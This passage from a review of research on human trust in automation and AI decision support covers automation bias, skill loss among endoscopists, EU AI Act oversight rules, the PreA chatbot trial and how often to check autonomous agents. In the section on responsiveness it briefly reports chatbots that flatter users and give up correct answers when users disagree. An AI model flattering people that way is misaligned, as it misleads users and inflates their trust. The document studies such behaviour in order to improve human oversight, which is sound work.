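Wischnewski and colleagues suggest how much users engage with the system as another possible signal. Too little engagement could mean that users trust the system too much, and too much engagement could mean the opposite. But experienced users may also engage less because they need fewer steps to check an answer. None of the 96 papers the researchers surveyed tested a way of calibrating trust in the field, so it is unclear how often such prompts would come at the wrong time, or how quickly users would learn to ignore them.

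### The skill that checking requires

Prompts and incentives can't help a user who no longer knows what an error looks like. Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied process operators, described how automation can cause this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.
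2. To do this well, the operator needs the skills that she would have used to do the work by hand.
3. Skills deteriorate when people don't use them.
4. The more reliable the machine is, the less practice the operator gets.
5. Operators of highly automated systems therefore need more training than before, even though they do less of the work.

Bainbridge also pointed out that designers often introduce a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. Designers then can't reasonably expect the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. Loss of skill would also make each check more effortful, so by Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, people would check less.

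A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues seems to show such a loss among doctors. It covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four centers in Poland that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

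This is what one would expect from Bainbridge's argument, but the study was observational, and other things changed as well. The centers performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including 734 with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier. The patients may also have differed. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients in the second period, a lower rate than without AI in the first. Since AI usually increases detection, something besides a loss of skill may have lowered the rate, although a large loss of skill could also explain the second period's low rates both with and without AI.

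The doctors also continued to perform many colonoscopies without AI, so they were still getting practice. If the AI did cause the decline, they may have become less attentive without it, rather than forgotten how to recognize an adenoma. The study measured how well they worked without AI, not how well they noticed its errors. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then measure how well both groups find adenomas alone and catch the AI's mistakes.

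In the meantime, regularly working without the machine is a sensible precaution where an undetected failure could do serious harm. However, patients examined without AI may lose the benefit of a system that usually helps.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring and credit decisions. Providers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limitations, interpret their output, and override or stop them. The design must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

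These duties do not apply yet. As The National Law Review reported in July 2026, an amending law has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses that the act itself lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that fall under other EU safety laws.

Awareness alone probably won't make overseers much better at catching errors. The strongest evidence that it helps comes from Skitka's training experiment. Students who learned about omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. But they were also taught how to prevent the errors and told to verify every instruction, so awareness may not explain the whole difference. They still followed more than 40 percent of the wrong instructions, and they missed as many unannounced events as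 the other students.

Most students in the life-support experiment who received only a warning still overlooked the aid's first miss. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions." This is right if it means training doesn't eliminate the bias, but Skitka's results show that training can reduce one kind of error.

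Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In general, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than individuals, but they did not check separately. Separate checks should work better if neither person assumes the other will find the mistake.

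A provider might try to satisfy the awareness requirement with a warning in the manual or on the screen, but this kind of measure has the weakest support. Training in which overseers experience the system's typical failures is better supported. An organization could also test its oversight by adding cases with known errors to a test set and counting how many its staff catch.

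## Which findings carry over to AI decision support

Training with real failures made engineering students check a simulated life-support system more carefully. A hospital that wants to train its radiologists in the same way has to assume that the result also holds for a different machine, different people and a different setting. Much of the advice drawn from research on older automation depends on an argument with four premises:

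1. People form trust in AI by the same processes as trust in older automation.
2. AI resembles older automation in the features that those processes respond to.
3. The people in the experiments resemble the people who use AI.
4. People behave at work much as they do in the laboratory.

If all four assumptions hold, findings about pumps and autopilots should also apply to AI decision support at work. Findings from experiments that already use an AI system depend only on the assumptions about participants and setting. If an assumption fails, the finding may still be true of AI, but other evidence is needed to support it.

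### How people come to trust a system

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combined studies of what predicts people's trust in robots. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) did the same for AI. Both papers sorted the predictors into characteristics of the machine, the person and the situation.

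| | Robots (2011) | AI (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 10 with correlations, 11 with experimental comparisons | 65 articles |
| Systems | Robots only, no decision aids | Chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms |
| Effect of the machine | Correlation 0.24, experimental effect 0.67 | Significant |
| Effect of the situation | Correlation 0.11, experimental effect 0.47 | Significant |
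| Effect of the person | Correlation 0.09, experimental effect −0.02 | Significant |

(The experimental effects are in standard deviations.)

A robot's performance, such as its reliability, was the strongest predictor of trust, with a correlation of 0.34. Attributes such as its personality or humanlike appearance had a correlation of only 0.03. The gap was smaller in experiments, where performance had an effect size of 0.71 and attributes 0.47, though the performance figure came from just two studies. Kaplan and colleagues found that both reliability and humanlike features predicted trust in AI.

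The two meta-analyses may be compatible despite their apparent disagreement about whether trust depends on who the user is. A significant effect can be small, and an analysis of more studies can detect weaker effects. The robot estimate is also uncertain, because the two experiments behind it had very different results (0.01 and −0.88). Hancock and colleagues warned that they had found too few studies to conclude that people's characteristics don't matter.

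People's general trust in automation seems to matter for AI too, at least at the start. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, before participants had seen the AI do anything, they expected it to be right about 8 percentage points more often for each additional point they scored on a five-point scale of general trust in automation.

The comparison is a weak test of whether trust in AI works like trust in older automation. Kaplan and colleagues counted robots and automated vehicles as AI, so the two analyses partly cover the same kinds of machines. Even if the same factors predict trust in both, people may form that trust in different ways.

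### What correlations with trust can't show

A correlation shows whether trust tends to rise with another variable, but not whether the level of trust is right. Suppose five AI systems are right 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time, and users give them average trust ratings of 6.0, 6.1, 6.2, 6.3 and 6.4 out of 7. Accuracy and trust are perfectly correlated, but the resolution of users' trust is poor, because they trust the system that is right 50 percent of the time almost as much as the one that is right 90 percent of the time.

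Correlations also don't show what people will do. In the robot studies, researchers almost always measured trust with one questionnaire after a single interaction. Hancock and colleagues point out that people who report trusting a robot don't always act accordingly. They describe an armed robot that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. The soldiers' behavior matched their distrust, but a trust rating taken after one demonstration might not have predicted that they would leave the robot unused.

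Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, analyzed 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system is and how much people trust it. Explanations may help people recognize good systems, or they may persuade people whether or not the system is right, as Bansal and colleagues found. The correlation alone does not show which is happening.

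Some things that raise trust have nothing to do with how well a system works. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that designers can use the findings of their meta-analysis to build systems that people trust more or less, as required. In *Trust in AI*, a talk about the meta-analysis, Hancock (2021) warned that doing so could increase trust "even in malevolent systems."

Better evidence comes from tracking how trust changes. In Biswas and colleagues' study, participants' beliefs about the AI lagged behind its performance, as the plant operators' trust did. Self-confidence also mattered, although the paper's introduction suggests otherwise. In the statistical model that included both factors, people were more likely to leave a question to the AI if they thought it was accurate and less likely if they were confident in themselves.

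People therefore seem to learn about AI through some of the same processes they used to learn about older machines. The evidence is strongest for situations where people see the outcome of every case, as these participants did.

### What general-purpose AI changes

The pump in the pasteurization plant did one job. Some of its errors were visible on the displays or in the flow of milk, and it worked the same way unless the experimenter introduced a fault. A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, differs in all three ways.

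A chatbot does many jobs through one interface, with no separate components that its users can see. Muir and Moray's operators, by contrast, could distrust the pump without distrusting an independent component of the same plant. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, the simulated AI was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel planning and 90 percent on questions about images. Participants carried their impression of it from one task to the next. Once the researchers controlled for that impression, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task had no detectable effect on what participants expected on the next one.

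A model can also do well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. Its errors then seem random to users, and with more experience they may learn its average accuracy but not when to overrule it.

Developers also update their models, and an update can make past experience misleading. Suppose a user's trust in a chatbot matches its 90 percent accuracy, and an update lowers that accuracy to 60 percent. If her trust moves 30 percent of the way toward the evidence each time she checks an answer, it will fall on average to about 65 percent after five checks. But if she checks only one answer in ten, she will have used about 50 answers by then. Biswas and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy fixed within each task, so their experiment doesn't show how people respond to an update.

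This calculation assumes that she recognizes an error when she checks. A chatbot's wrong answers are often as fluent as its right ones, so someone who doesn't know the answer may not notice the error. Overtrust tends to correct itself when a machine's failures are visible, so it may persist when they are not.

Some AI systems still resemble older automation. A program that reads mammograms has one function, and a hospital can test each new version before using it. Older machines could also fail with little sign of it, as the Royal Majesty's GPS did. Findings about older automation are therefore safer to apply to specialized AI tools than to chatbots, especially findings that depend on users noticing errors.

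### Responsiveness as well as reliability

A chatbot's user can also change what it does by rejecting an answer, explaining what she wanted and asking for another. The plant's operators could take over from the pump's controller but couldn't explain their goals to it.

In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) argue that research on calibration neglects how people and automation influence each other. Their framework has four parts: the situation in which someone decides whether to trust, the signals each side gives and interprets, the sequence of their interactions, and the strategies they follow. They suggest that as automation becomes more capable, its responsiveness to people and its ability to resolve conflicting goals may matter more to designers than its reliability.

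For example, a traveler with a small child asks an AI system for the cheapest flight, and it finds one with a six-hour wait in the middle of the night. The answer is correct, so it would count as a success in a reliability test, but the flight is useless to her. A more responsive system might ask who is traveling, or suggest something better when she objects. Whether she should trust the system depends partly on how it handles her objection.

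This is a good reason to measure responsiveness, but a weaker reason to rank it above reliability. A chatbot is also being responsive when it gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattering replies increased people's trust in chatbots, although a chatbot's agreement was poor evidence that the user was right. To distinguish a system that changes its answer because of new information from one that changes it just because the user disagrees, researchers would again need some standard for a good answer.

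Chiou and Lee's argument is also conceptual. They reviewed existing research and didn't test whether people make better decisions with a more responsive system. Their proposal applies most clearly to work that takes several exchanges between a person and the system, such as planning a trip. It adds less for a program that gives a radiologist one score per scan.

### Who takes part in the experiments

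The plant's operators were usually students who trained for hours on one system. Experiments on AI advice more often use people recruited online, who get a brief introduction and work with the system in a single session.

Online participants may resemble casual chatbot users, since both groups are mostly untrained and choose how much effort to make. But participants have less reason to care about the answer, and some take shortcuts. Biswas and colleagues received 293 submissions and excluded 35 for breaking the rules, for example by trying to find the solutions in the website's code, and another 18 for failing comprehension checks.

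Researchers can remove participants who cheat, but other shortcuts are harder to detect. A participant who accepts every AI answer to finish sooner produces the same data as one who trusts the AI too much. At work, someone who rushed through the study might check the AI's answers carefully because a mistake would have consequences for her.

Professionals differ from other participants, but not in a consistent direction. Pilots relied on automation more than students did in Riley's study, whereas professional forecasters gave an algorithm's advice less weight than other people did. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced radiologists did. Holding students accountable reduced their errors, but accountability had no significant effect on airline pilots.

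A hospital therefore can't take a result from students and adjust it by a fixed amount for expertise. Skilled users may know enough to catch an error, but years of good experience with a system may also make them less inclined to look for one. The most useful experiments would give novices and professionals the same cases and the same AI, as Dratsch and colleagues did with radiologists at three levels of experience.

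According to Hancock's talk, the AI meta-analysis excluded samples from vulnerable populations, such as medical patients and people under 18. Its results therefore provide little evidence about teenagers who ask a chatbot for advice or patients who ask one about a diagnosis.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

People may also behave differently at work than in experiments because they use a system for longer and learn more about its results. Berger and colleagues cite a survey by Vivian Lai and colleagues of 124 studies of decisions made with AI, only six of which told participants the correct answers. They also cite research showing that people judge probabilities much better after experiencing them repeatedly than after reading a description. An experiment without feedback could therefore make people look worse at using AI than they would become with practice.

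Laboratory experiments could make people look better at catching a system's errors than they are in practice. Participants have more reason to be suspicious when an experimenter plants errors in a third of the cases than users have with a system that is wrong once a month. Few participants have relied on the same machine for years without trouble, as the officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had.

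Field studies can settle some of these questions. For example, the cry-wolf effect seen in the laboratory did not appear among air traffic controllers, who had other ways to discover a conflict.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a larger field test of AI in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. Their randomized trial at two hospitals in western China included 111 specialists and 2,069 patients or accompanying relatives. Two thirds of the participants talked to a chatbot, PreA, before seeing the specialist, half of them with help from staff. PreA asked about symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with up to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. For the remaining third, the specialist received only the patient's age and sex.

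Specialists spent an average of about 15 seconds reading each PreA report. Their consultations with patients who had used the chatbot by themselves lasted 3.14 minutes on average, compared with 4.41 minutes for patients who hadn't used it. Both specialists and patients rated the chatbot's effects on care favorably.

Tao and colleagues also tested whether specialists were adopting the chatbot's assessments without thinking for themselves. They trained a classifier on some of the specialists' 876 notes and tested whether it could identify which of the remaining notes were on patients who had used PreA. The classifier did no better than chance. They also found no significant differences between groups in history-taking, physical examinations, or the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments. They call the result "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content."

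### What the notes could miss

The result is good evidence that specialists weren't copying the chatbot's text into their notes. But Tao and colleagues had designed the trial to prevent this, by showing the report on the patient's phone instead of the specialist's computer. A hospital that puts AI reports into its records system might see more copying.

The result is much weaker evidence that the PreA chatbot didn't influence decisions. A specialist could accept its diagnosis and record it in her own words. The comparison of structured data covered the number of diagnoses she made and tests she ordered, not which ones. If she had replaced one diagnosis with another because of PreA, the count would have stayed the same.

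Occasional harm would be especially hard to detect. If 10 percent of the reports contained a wrong diagnosis and specialists accepted a third of these, only about 19 of the 576 notes on patients who had used PreA would contain a resulting error. The errors would also differ from one another, since the trial covered 24 medical disciplines, so a classifier that looks for a common pattern in the notes could easily miss them.

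The same specialists saw patients with and without PreA reports. If they learned from the reports to ask a certain question or order a certain test, they may have done the same for patients without reports, which would make the two sets of notes more alike.

Other results suggest that specialists did use the suggestions. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found PreA useful for making decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features. PreA's diagnoses matched the specialists' notes in 66.7 percent of cases and contradicted them in at most 5.7 percent. In the rest, the specialist had recorded no diagnosis, so PreA and the specialists agreed in at least 92 percent of the cases that could be compared.

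High agreement doesn't show that specialists were following the PreA chatbot. To measure its influence, the researchers would also have needed to run PreA for the other patients and hide those reports from the specialists, as Cusacovich and colleagues did in their simulated consultations. A hospital trial could combine that design with later evidence of which diagnoses were right.

The trial still shows, as laboratory studies can't, that busy specialists will read an AI report if it takes a few seconds, and that the report can shorten consultations in an overcrowded hospital. Tao and colleagues didn't compare the diagnoses with patients' later outcomes, so it's unknown whether the specialists' decisions became more accurate.

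### Systems that act for hours without supervision

Some AI agents carry out a long series of actions and return finished work, rather than advising a person on each decision. Their users are more like the officers of a ship on autopilot than a physician considering a diagnosis.

In research on robots, neglect tolerance describes how a robot's performance declines when the person in charge turns to other tasks or the work becomes more complex. Hancock and colleagues argue that how long people leave a robot alone should match what it can do. Watching it constantly makes people neglect their own work, but if they leave it too long, they may struggle to understand the situation when they return. The concept describes this problem well, but their meta-analysis contains no estimate of how well people solve it.

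An agent's early mistakes can also affect everything it does afterward. If a programming agent misunderstands the task in the first hour, it may spend the next five building on that mistake. The harm from an unnoticed fault then grows faster than in the earlier calculation of how often an operator should check a machine, which assumed that each hour did the same amount of harm.

Suppose instead that the cost grows with the square of the time for which a fault goes unnoticed. If each check costs *c*, faults begin *r* times per hour, and a fault that goes unnoticed for *t* hours costs *q* × *t*², then checking every *T* hours has an average hourly cost of

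*c*/*T* + *r* × *q* × *T*²/3

which is lowest when

*T* = ∛(3*c* / (2 × *r* × *q*))

In the earlier calculation, if faults became a hundred times rarer, the operator should wait 10 times as long between checks. Here she should wait only about 4.6 times as long. A user may be right to check an agent less often as it improves, but she can easily reduce her checks too much.

Most experiments can't show whether people make this mistake. In monitoring studies, participants watch live displays during short sessions. In advice studies, researchers compare a person's answer with the machine's on each case, but someone who hands a day's work to the machine never produces her own answers to compare.

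### What carries over

The table sorts the main findings by how well they apply to AI decision support, and ends with systems that act by themselves.

| Finding | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust lags behind a machine's performance | Carried over | People corrected their beliefs about a simulated AI at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. |
| People weigh trust in a machine against confidence in themselves | Carried over | Both affected whether people let an AI answer for them, though beliefs about the AI mattered more. |
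| People follow wrong recommendations | Carried over | Radiologists, physicians and chatbot users all did so in experiments. |
| Praise from a computer improves people's opinion of it | Carried over | Flattering chatbots gained more trust. |
| Distrust of one component doesn't spread to independent ones | Carried over with changes | A chatbot has no visible components, and people carry beliefs about it from task to task. |
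| Distrust lasts longer than overtrust | Carried over with changes | Overtrust corrects itself only if users can see the errors. |
| People avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes | Carried over with changes | People who prefer human advisers can still give AI advice as much weight. |
| People monitor a consistently reliable machine less | Untested | Users of AI advice usually have an answer to judge, not a display to watch. |
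| False alarms make people respond more slowly to true ones | Untested | The study of sepsis alerts measured the model's accuracy, not how staff responded. |
| Experiencing failures in training makes people check more | Untested | The experiments used an aid with few kinds of failure, and a general-purpose model has many. |
| People miss faults in systems that act for hours without supervision | Untested | Grounded ships show that it happens, but experiments with short sessions can't show how often it would happen with AI agents. |
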